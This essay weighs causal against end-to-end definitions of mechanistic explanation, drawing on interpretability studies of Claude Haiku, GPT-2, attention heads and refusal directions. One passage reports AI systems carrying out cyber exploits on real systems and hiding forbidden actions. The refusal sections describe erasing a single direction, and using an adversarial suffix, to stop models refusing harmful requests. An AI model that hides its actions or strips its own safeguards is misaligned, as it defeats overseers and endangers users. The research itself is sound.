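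In the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends from "Sally" back to "Aunt" when "Sally" has a "first name" feature and "Aunt" has a "title preceding name" feature. These heads add to "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of about 3–10% of all heads. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead.

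This is a two-head mechanism like the one in small models, but at least some of the matching uses meanings as well as tokens. On a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", each kind of match raised the score independently. The result shows much of how a large model finds the token to copy, the link that Saphra and Wiegreffe said was missing, but only for a few prompts.

A decomposed score explains only part of a head's attention, because the weight on each position also depends on the scores at the others. If "Sally" scores 5 and one other token scores 0, the softmax gives "Sally" over 99% of the weight. If the other token also scores 5, "Sally" gets half. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at every position, but they have to inspect them by hand to learn why a head did not attend somewhere. They also left out the effect of position. If the text had mentioned two aunts, the heads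 would probably need to favour the more recent one.

Asked in a multiple-choice question when World War II ended, Haiku picked option B, "1945". The original graph only linked the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer. Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution to find heads that attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and they could change Haiku's choice by moving this feature to another option. They then tried to trace how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct. The graph pointed to features for the year and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

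Sometimes most of the computation lies in selecting which attention heads carry information. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues had expected it to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. Similar features on "banana" fed the answer in both cases, but through different heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits the object and another when it doesn't, and each set's output leads to a different answer. A graph that treats attention as fixed would show nearly the same inputs for opposite answers, but would not show why the answers differ.

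### Attention research in 2026

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduces a tool for examining an attention head across many different texts, and applies QK attribution to less literal kinds of induction. One of Haiku's heads attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of poetry to the line break after "dream". The match depends on a shared vowel sound rather than a shared token. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. In this case, Luger and colleagues can explain both where the head attends and what it writes.

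Most of the other heads that Luger and colleagues examined were harder to describe. One attends between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Attributions on individual examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit they had no reason to expect from the individual explanations. The same head also joins the parts of long words and links one line break to another.

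In a different head, Luger and colleagues isolated a mechanism by which a country attends to cities that don't belong to it. They used 185 artificial sentences, each listing four cities in a country and one foreign city. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. Luger and colleagues don't think this mechanism fully explains even how the head handles places in ordinary text.

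*HeadVis* identifies a more general obstacle, which is that nobody knows how to split an attention layer into features that each have a simple effect, as transcoders can for an MLP layer. One head can do several unrelated jobs, several heads may share one job, and a single job may be too complicated to reduce to one pair of directions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) splits the space where queries and keys interact into a few low-dimensional parts and identifies some that correspond to categories of meaning. Both projects make individual heads easier to explain, but neither yields a complete, readable replacement for attention.

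### One prompt and one token at a time

Each attribution graph explains one prediction on one prompt. The Dallas graph shows how Haiku got from Dallas to Texas in one sentence, and the Oakland graph suggests it does something similar elsewhere. But neither establishes how Haiku answers questions about capitals in general.

Features are often too specific to combine into a general account. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Different features promoted "during" in different contexts, and larger transcoders split these features more finely. A transcoder with more features leaves less of the computation in error nodes, but its explanations may apply to fewer prompts.

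Researchers can avoid the restriction to one prompt by studying the connections between features directly, since these don't depend on the input. But many strong connections link features that are never active together, and so have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues had more success with addition, where they could plot each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes. One route computes the last digit, 5, while others compute the sum's approximate size, and combining these results gives 95.

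Even for addition, the explanation predicts the results of interventions imperfectly. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. Suppressing the features for 9 should then have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers had also mislabelled some features before they saw the full plots. For example, they took a feature for "6 plus 9" to be one for any sum ending in 5. Such mistakes are presumably harder to notice with features for refusals or emotions, because nobody can list all their possible inputs.

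The graphs also normally show only active features, although a prediction may depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that become inactive when it recognises the subject of a question. To explain why it makes up an answer, researchers need to know what switched these features off. They can add inactive features to a graph, but must first know which of the millions to add.

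Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens raises a further difficulty. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. The researchers could change the line's last word by changing features there, but the same change at any other token had no effect. They found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined.

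The poem shows that a graph can connect a word to a plan formed several tokens earlier. But the graph for "rabbit" treats the rest of the line as part of the prompt, although Haiku also wrote those words. To explain the whole line, researchers would need a graph for every token and an account of how the plan affected each one. An answer of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 graphs, each with its own error nodes and fixed attention patterns.

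The end-to-end definition doesn't specify whether the output is the next token's logits or an entire answer. If it is the logits, the Dallas graph comes close to covering the pathway. If it is an entire answer, the pathway runs through the model many times, and each token the model generates becomes an input to the next run. The graphs explain the probabilities at each step, but the words that appear may also depend on random sampling.

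### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the previous year. Its main focus had been a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

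Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgent needs. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss problems. Claude and other AI systems have also misbehaved, including by carrying out cyber exploits against real systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to a particular act, and they can't wait for a theory of the whole network.

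Google DeepMind's team had made a similar choice a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results. Since two leading teams have stopped making full explanation their main aim, they probably don't expect to achieve it soon, or at least not soon enough. This doesn't mean full explanation is impossible, because a team could reasonably postpone a feasible ten-year project for more urgent work.

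Some researchers have become more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the broader argument as a working hypothesis. If this is right, researchers could build graphs from the network's own neurons, without transcoders, which introduce errors. They would still have to explain the attention patterns and find a short description of what thousands of neurons do together.

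The change at Anthropic is at most indirect evidence about how hard complete explanations are to produce, and it doesn't settle whether research needs one to count as mechanistic. Advocates of the End-to-end definition can say that large models have few mechanistic explanations so far, just as chemists kept their definition of "element" even though some elements were hard to isolate. But the team's new work will often produce results that the definitions classify differently. For example, an investigator who shows by intervention that one internal representation led a model to hide a forbidden action has found a cause of the concealment, and may not need to explain every step from the prompt to the last token.

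## The case for counting partial explanations as mechanistic

The investigator's finding about the hidden action would count as mechanistic as it stands under the Causal definition, but not under the End-to-end definition. The simplest argument for the Causal definition is that researchers already call such partial results mechanistic.

### Curve circuits and the argument from usage

The curve circuits from the original Circuits thread are a better test of this argument than induction heads. Researchers agree on where the curve circuits stop, but they disagree about whether the induction-head circuit runs from input to output.

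In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular orientation. Each has positive connections from earlier neurons that detect lines and smaller curves along the same arc, and negative connections from neurons that detect curves facing the other way. In *Curve Circuits*, Nick Cammarata and colleagues (2021) traced this wiring back through the earlier layers. They then wrote weights by hand following the same design, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the learned ones.

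This explanation starts at the pixels and ends at the curve detector, a neuron in the middle of the network. It describes how an arc in a picture makes the neuron respond, but not how that response helps the model answer "teapot". The explanation is causal because we can calculate from the weights how changing an earlier neuron would affect the curve detector. It therefore satisfies the Causal definition but fails the End-to-end definition, even though Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this kind of work.

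An advocate of the stricter definition can reply that early examples don't fix a term's meaning forever. Biologists, for example, had good reasons to stop calling whales fish. Excluding curve circuits also doesn't have to imply that they matter less, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't use "mechanistic" as praise.

This is a good reply to anyone who takes the exclusion as an insult, but it doesn't fully answer the argument from usage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi appeal to usage to support their own definition. They say that causal-mechanistic explanations are necessary to the practice of active researchers, and they restrict the field to explanations of models, rather than of larger software systems, because researchers happen to have settled on models. The same researchers regularly publish explanations with gaps, so if their practice is a reason to accept the other conditions, it is also a reason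 to doubt the condition that forbids gaps.

A field can improve its vocabulary, so current usage alone doesn't settle what "mechanistic" should mean. Advocates of the end-to-end definition would have to show that their narrower meaning is more useful, which depends partly on what researchers can do with explanations that cover only part of the path from input to output.

### What researchers learned from the refusal direction

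Chat models usually decline harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each, one direction in the residual stream that strongly affected whether the model refused. Erasing this direction from a model's activations mostly stopped it from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones; for example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

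The direction is clearly a cause of refusal, and the result held across several families of models. But Arditi and colleagues did not trace how a model gets from a prompt to this direction, or from the direction to the words of a refusal. They examined only part of the first step, in one small model, using a single *adversarial suffix*, which is text added to a harmful request to make a model comply. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request, but when the suffix was present they attended to it instead and contributed much less.

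Arditi and colleagues call their paper "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to find such directions. They also acknowledge that they don't know what the direction means. It might represent refusal, harm, danger, or something people have no word for. Researchers can therefore intervene to change a behaviour, and learn from this that a model's safety training is fragile, while most of the path from input to output remains unexplained.

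*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the end of the user's request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the formatting tokens after it cluster by whether the model refuses. *Steering* the model along the harmfulness direction, which means adding that direction to its activations as it runs, also produced refusals, so refusals alone couldn't show whether a direction represented harmfulness or refusal. The researchers therefore designed a task in which they expected the two directions to have opposite effects, and the results matched that prediction.

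Refusal also turned out to involve more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a multi-dimensional cone of directions that all affect refusal, and investigates whether they work through independent mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, including prompts that are harmful, leave out necessary information, or ask for something the model can't do. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction.

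Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed more in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Removing the safety direction, by contrast, nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of the time on prompts that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that those refusals rely partly on other components.

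Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, explained more of the route from the steering direction to the answer. They compared steered and unsteered runs of three models and estimated how much each connection after the steered layer contributed to the change. About 10% of these connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect, measured by the difference in logits between the tokens that the steered and unsteered models would output. Randomly chosen sets of twice as many connections recovered less than 10%.

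They also found that steering barely changes where attention heads attend. When they fixed every attention score at its unsteered value, steering performance fell by only 8.83%. The direction works mainly by changing what the heads copy and what the MLPs compute.

Cheng and colleagues may also have found part of why different directions have similar effects. In two of the models, they compared steering vectors from three methods. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but the circuits they acted through overlapped by about 90% or more. All three methods targeted safety refusals, so the finding may not extend to the other kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues studied.

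Advocates of either definition can cite this history. Those who favor the End-to-end definition can say that an incomplete explanation encouraged the false belief that refusal is one simple thing represented in one place. Those who favor the Causal definition can answer that the results of the original interventions still hold, and that researchers corrected the interpretation with more partial studies. None of those studies needed a complete path from prompt to refusal. The argument for the Causal definition seems stronger, provided that people describe the original result as a way to change refusal, not as *the* mechanism of refusal.

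### One component on every input

Researchers can also learn about more than one task from a partial explanation. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the indirect object task, the model completes a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". In the other, the model reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same, even though the tasks look unrelated.

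Merullo and colleagues used this overlap to correct the model's mistakes. GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time, apparently because some heads that rule out wrong answers in the names task did not do so with colours. When they intervened on four middle-layer heads to make them act as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

If many tasks share components, explaining one component helps explain many behaviours. If only complete pathways counted, researchers would get no credit for a well-tested account of a shared component until they had fully explained a task that uses it. Biologists studied enzymes for decades before they could trace all the reactions the enzymes took part in, and it would be strange to say they made no progress in that time.

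But Merullo and colleagues discovered the reuse by tracing two circuits across most of their length. If they had studied only one head, they wouldn't have known which tasks shared it. A shared head may also contribute differently to each task. For example, the induction heads in the names circuit supply a position instead of predicting a word. The evidence for reuse therefore supports both studying individual components and tracing circuits, which seem more like stages of one project than rivals.

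In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach and tried to explain everything one attention head does. The head is in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 small and is one of the two negative name-mover heads, which lower the logit of the right answer in the names task. Wang and colleagues could only guess at its purpose.

McDougall and colleagues found that the head corrects a tendency to repeat words. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers raise the logit of "love", which has just appeared. The head works as follows:

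1. It reads from the residual stream that the model is about to predict "love".
2. It attends to the earlier "love" in the text.
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more room for "war".

The researchers found evidence in the head's weights for this mechanism and tested it on ordinary web text. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

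This account also explains the puzzle in the names task. The head lowers the logit for "Mary" because earlier heads promote that name and it has already appeared in the sentence. Wang and colleagues traced nearly the whole path from the names to the answer but didn't learn this, because they studied the head on only one kind of sentence.

Covering one component on all inputs is different from covering one task from end to end. The names circuit has more span, since it reaches almost from input to output, but it applies only to sentences of one pattern. The account of copy suppression has wider scope. It covers one head out of 144 on almost any text, but doesn't explain why earlier layers predict "love" or "Mary". Someone who wanted to predict the effect of deleting that head from a working model would learn more from the copy suppression account.

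This head may be unusually simple. Luger and colleagues found heads in a larger model that perform several unrelated functions, and a one-sentence account of such a head would leave out much of what it does. Even for the head in GPT-2 small, nearly a quarter of the effect remains unexplained. Partial explanations, like explanations of complete pathways, can be incomplete in scope.

### The cost of finding circuits

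Smaller targets are also easier to search. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are $2^{144}$ possible sets of heads, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. A single layer has 12 heads and only 4,096 sets, which a computer can check one by one. To search the whole model, researchers need an algorithm that doesn't check every set.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) investigates whether fast algorithms of this kind can exist. It turns many questions about circuits into precise *queries* and works out how hard each is to answer for a multi-layer perceptron. In a basic query, the algorithm receives a network, one input and a number $k$, and must determine whether some circuit with at most $k$ neurons by itself produces the network's answer to that input.

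This query is *NP-complete*. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but no algorithm can quickly find one in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is harder still, because even checking a candidate may require searching for an input on which it fails. Adolfi and colleagues also show that many queries remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

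Some less ambitious queries are easy to answer. Suppose a researcher wants a circuit that gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. Starting with the full network, they can delete neurons one by one until the answer changes, then put back the last one they deleted. The resulting circuit gives the right answer, but not without that neuron. This takes at most one test per neuron. The circuit may still contain many useless neurons, but the researcher knows at least one place to intervene.

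These results mean researchers shouldn't expect a fast method that always finds the smallest circuit. They should also be wary of claims that a circuit is minimal just because a search stopped at it.

The results don't show that complete explanations of trained networks are infeasible. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases of a problem, and trained networks may not be among them. Engineers routinely solve large scheduling problems, for example, even though such problems are NP-complete in general. The End-to-end definition requires a complete pathway but not the smallest one, so an explanation can satisfy it without an answer to the hardest queries. The same difficulty also applies to partial explanations, since finding the smallest circuit inside one part of a network is the same kind of task on a smaller scale.

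Explaining the whole path from input to output takes a lot of work, which is a good reason to begin with a part. But it is a weak reason to prefer one definition over another, because a goal can be hard to reach and still be the right one.

### Levels of mechanism and practical goals

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives a more philosophical defence of partial explanations. Williams and colleagues object to the idea that a network has one true division into parts. Scientists can treat the firing of a neuron in the brain as a simple step in a larger mechanism, or they can explain the firing itself by a mechanism made of ion channels. Neither explanation is more mechanistic than the other. Interpretability researchers likewise choose a level of explanation according to whether they want to control a model's outputs, understand how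 it generalises or detect deception. Williams and colleagues call this view *explanatory pluralism*, the idea that science often needs several models of the same thing for different purposes.

This argument is convincing about detail, but it doesn't directly concern how much of the path an explanation must cover. A pluralist could accept explanations at every level of detail and still require each to run from input to output. The stronger argument is that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, so an explanation of one attention head, like one of an ion channel, can describe a whole mechanism, although a small one.

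Williams and colleagues hold that researchers can't understand a part's function in isolation, and must show that the part they identify has a well-defined causal role in the behaviour of the whole system. Supporters of partial explanations can easily overlook this condition. McDougall and colleagues met it by measuring how the attention head they studied changes the model's predictions. An account of a neuron would not meet it if nobody had connected the neuron to any output. The condition doesn't require a complete pathway, because an intervention can show that a part affects the output without explaining every step in between.

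In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommend that researchers first pick an ultimate goal, such as making AI systems safer, and then choose measurable *proxy tasks* on which success would be progress towards it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that results on these tasks replace internal measures, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations. A method can do well on internal measures while revealing little about what the model has learned.

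Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite research in which probes built on sparse autoencoder features failed on data unlike their training data. In their view, the training data had not determined which features should carry over. A pragmatist could answer that testing on more varied data, which the programme already encourages, finds such failures. But nobody can test every situation in advance, and understanding the cause of a failure helps to decide which tests to run.

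The pragmatic programme gives researchers a reason to do partial work, but no reason to call that work mechanistic. A pragmatist would count a plain probe that reliably warns of misuse as a success, even though it would fail the Causal definition. Someone who cares only about usefulness has little reason to defend any of the competing definitions.

### Where the causal definition should stop

If explaining part of the path is enough, critics may ask how small the part can be. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a causal mechanism as a function that turns some variables into others. This description covers true causal claims that explain nothing people want to know, such as that one neuron's activation is multiplied by 0.3 and added to the input of another, or that a model produces nonsense when a researcher deletes half of its layers.

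The End-to-end definition has the same difficulty at the other extreme, because a record of every calculation covers the whole path without explaining it. Neither definition supplies a standard for what counts as explaining. The Causal definition needs at least two conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The researcher describes what the component or stretch computes, and doesn't only show that it matters.
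- An intervention connects it to a stated target behaviour.

Copy suppression meets both conditions. Curve circuits clearly meet the first, and they meet the second to the extent that researchers have shown how curve detectors affect the classifier's answers. The refusal direction meets the second condition more clearly than the first. It has a very large effect on behaviour, but Arditi and colleagues could not say what it represents, so their first result is closer to discovering a cause than to describing a mechanism. Cheng and colleagues supplied some of the missing description by showing which parts of the later layers the direction acts on.

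The looser Internals definition would also admit a probe that merely detects refusal. A definition can accept explanations that cover only part of the path from input to output and still require causal evidence. Extending an explanation from one layer to three gives researchers more of the same kind of information, while moving from correlation to intervention answers a different question. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a layer whose activations accurately predict refusal. An earlier layer might represent some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Changing the activations would then not affect refusal, and no amount of further correlational evidence of the same kind would reveal this.

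In principle, completeness also marks a sharp boundary, as advocates of full span can argue, because a path either has gaps or doesn't. In practice, the best accounts of trained language models recover 87% of one effect or 89% of another, so the boundary depends on which measure researchers choose and what score they count as close enough. By contrast, researchers can usually agree on whether anyone performed an intervention, even if they disagree about whether it was well designed.

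### Stating what each claim covers

Joshi and colleagues offer a middle course that doesn't depend on where the boundary of "mechanistic" lies. They want researchers to say exactly what quantity they are measuring and to claim no more than their evidence supports. In 2023, *What's your Use Case?* made a related proposal to divide the broad aim of mechanistic interpretability into separate claims and evaluate each by its own method.

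The newer proposal uses a ladder of three kinds of question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Joshi and colleagues apply it to refusal:

| Question | What an answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| *Association:* do some activations predict refusal? | Refusal is detectable at this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| *Intervention:* does changing them change refusal? | Changing them here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
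| *Counterfactual:* would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have worked in this case | It would work on other prompts |

Arditi and colleagues describe the refusal direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". By the standards of Joshi and colleagues, this claims too much. The experiments show that changing the direction changes refusal on the tested prompts, but they leave open whether other routes to refusal exist. Joad and colleagues still saw refusals after they removed the safety direction, which suggests that this caution is justified.

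The top rung of the ladder, counterfactuals, is less clear for neural networks than for medicine. A doctor can't give the same patient two treatments at the same moment, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one activation the second time. That seems to answer the counterfactual question directly, but Joshi and colleagues reply that one must also specify what stays fixed. Their list of open problems includes when patching gives a true counterfactual.

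Researchers examined 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the kind of evidence each method could provide with the kind the claim's wording implied. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%.

These figures are only a rough guide. Language models did most of the classification, and a human-supervised check covered 43 of the claims. When seven models classified the claims independently, all seven agreed on the strength of the wording only 34.4% of the time, and their overall agreement on it fell below the threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The model that produced the main result found a gap in only 41.9% of claims when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt.

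The coding rules also treat "encodes" as the strongest kind of claim, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues recommend to researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. If a proposal to standardise such words uses one of them in two ways, the words are probably ambiguous enough to cause confusion. Joshi and colleagues warn that their study measures how readers could interpret the wording, and they don't want anyone to cite it as proof that the findings are unreliable. In a separate audit, Lin and Liu found that papers present measures such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions that would justify this.

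Researchers who use the checklist name the quantity they measured, compare their evidence with their claim, list the alternatives they haven't excluded, and say how they tested robustness. On the last line, they state what the claim applies to "and not beyond", and the example answer is GPT-2 small and subject-verb agreement in English.

That line covers models and inputs, but not how much of the pathway the researcher has explained. The ladder doesn't measure this either, since an intervention can support a claim about one head or a whole circuit. For this dispute, the checklist needs another entry stating where the explanation starts and ends. The results in this table show how much that entry can vary.

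| Explanation | Starts at | Ends at | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve circuits | Pixels | A neuron in a middle layer | Images |
| Refusal steering circuits | The steered layer | Next-token logits | Requests on which steering changed the answer |
| Copy suppression | What one head reads | That head's effect on predictions | Web text |
| Names circuit in GPT-2 small | The names in the sentence | Preference between two names | Sentences from 15 templates |

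The extra entry would also prevent a misunderstanding about the term "end-to-end". Cheng and colleagues describe their steering circuits as end-to-end, although they considered only connections from the steered layer onward. The term fits if the behaviour to be explained is the effect of adding a vector at that layer, because the circuits then run from the cause to its result. But the circuits don't explain how an ordinary harmful prompt leads an unsteered model to refuse, though a reader who saw only the label could easily think they did.
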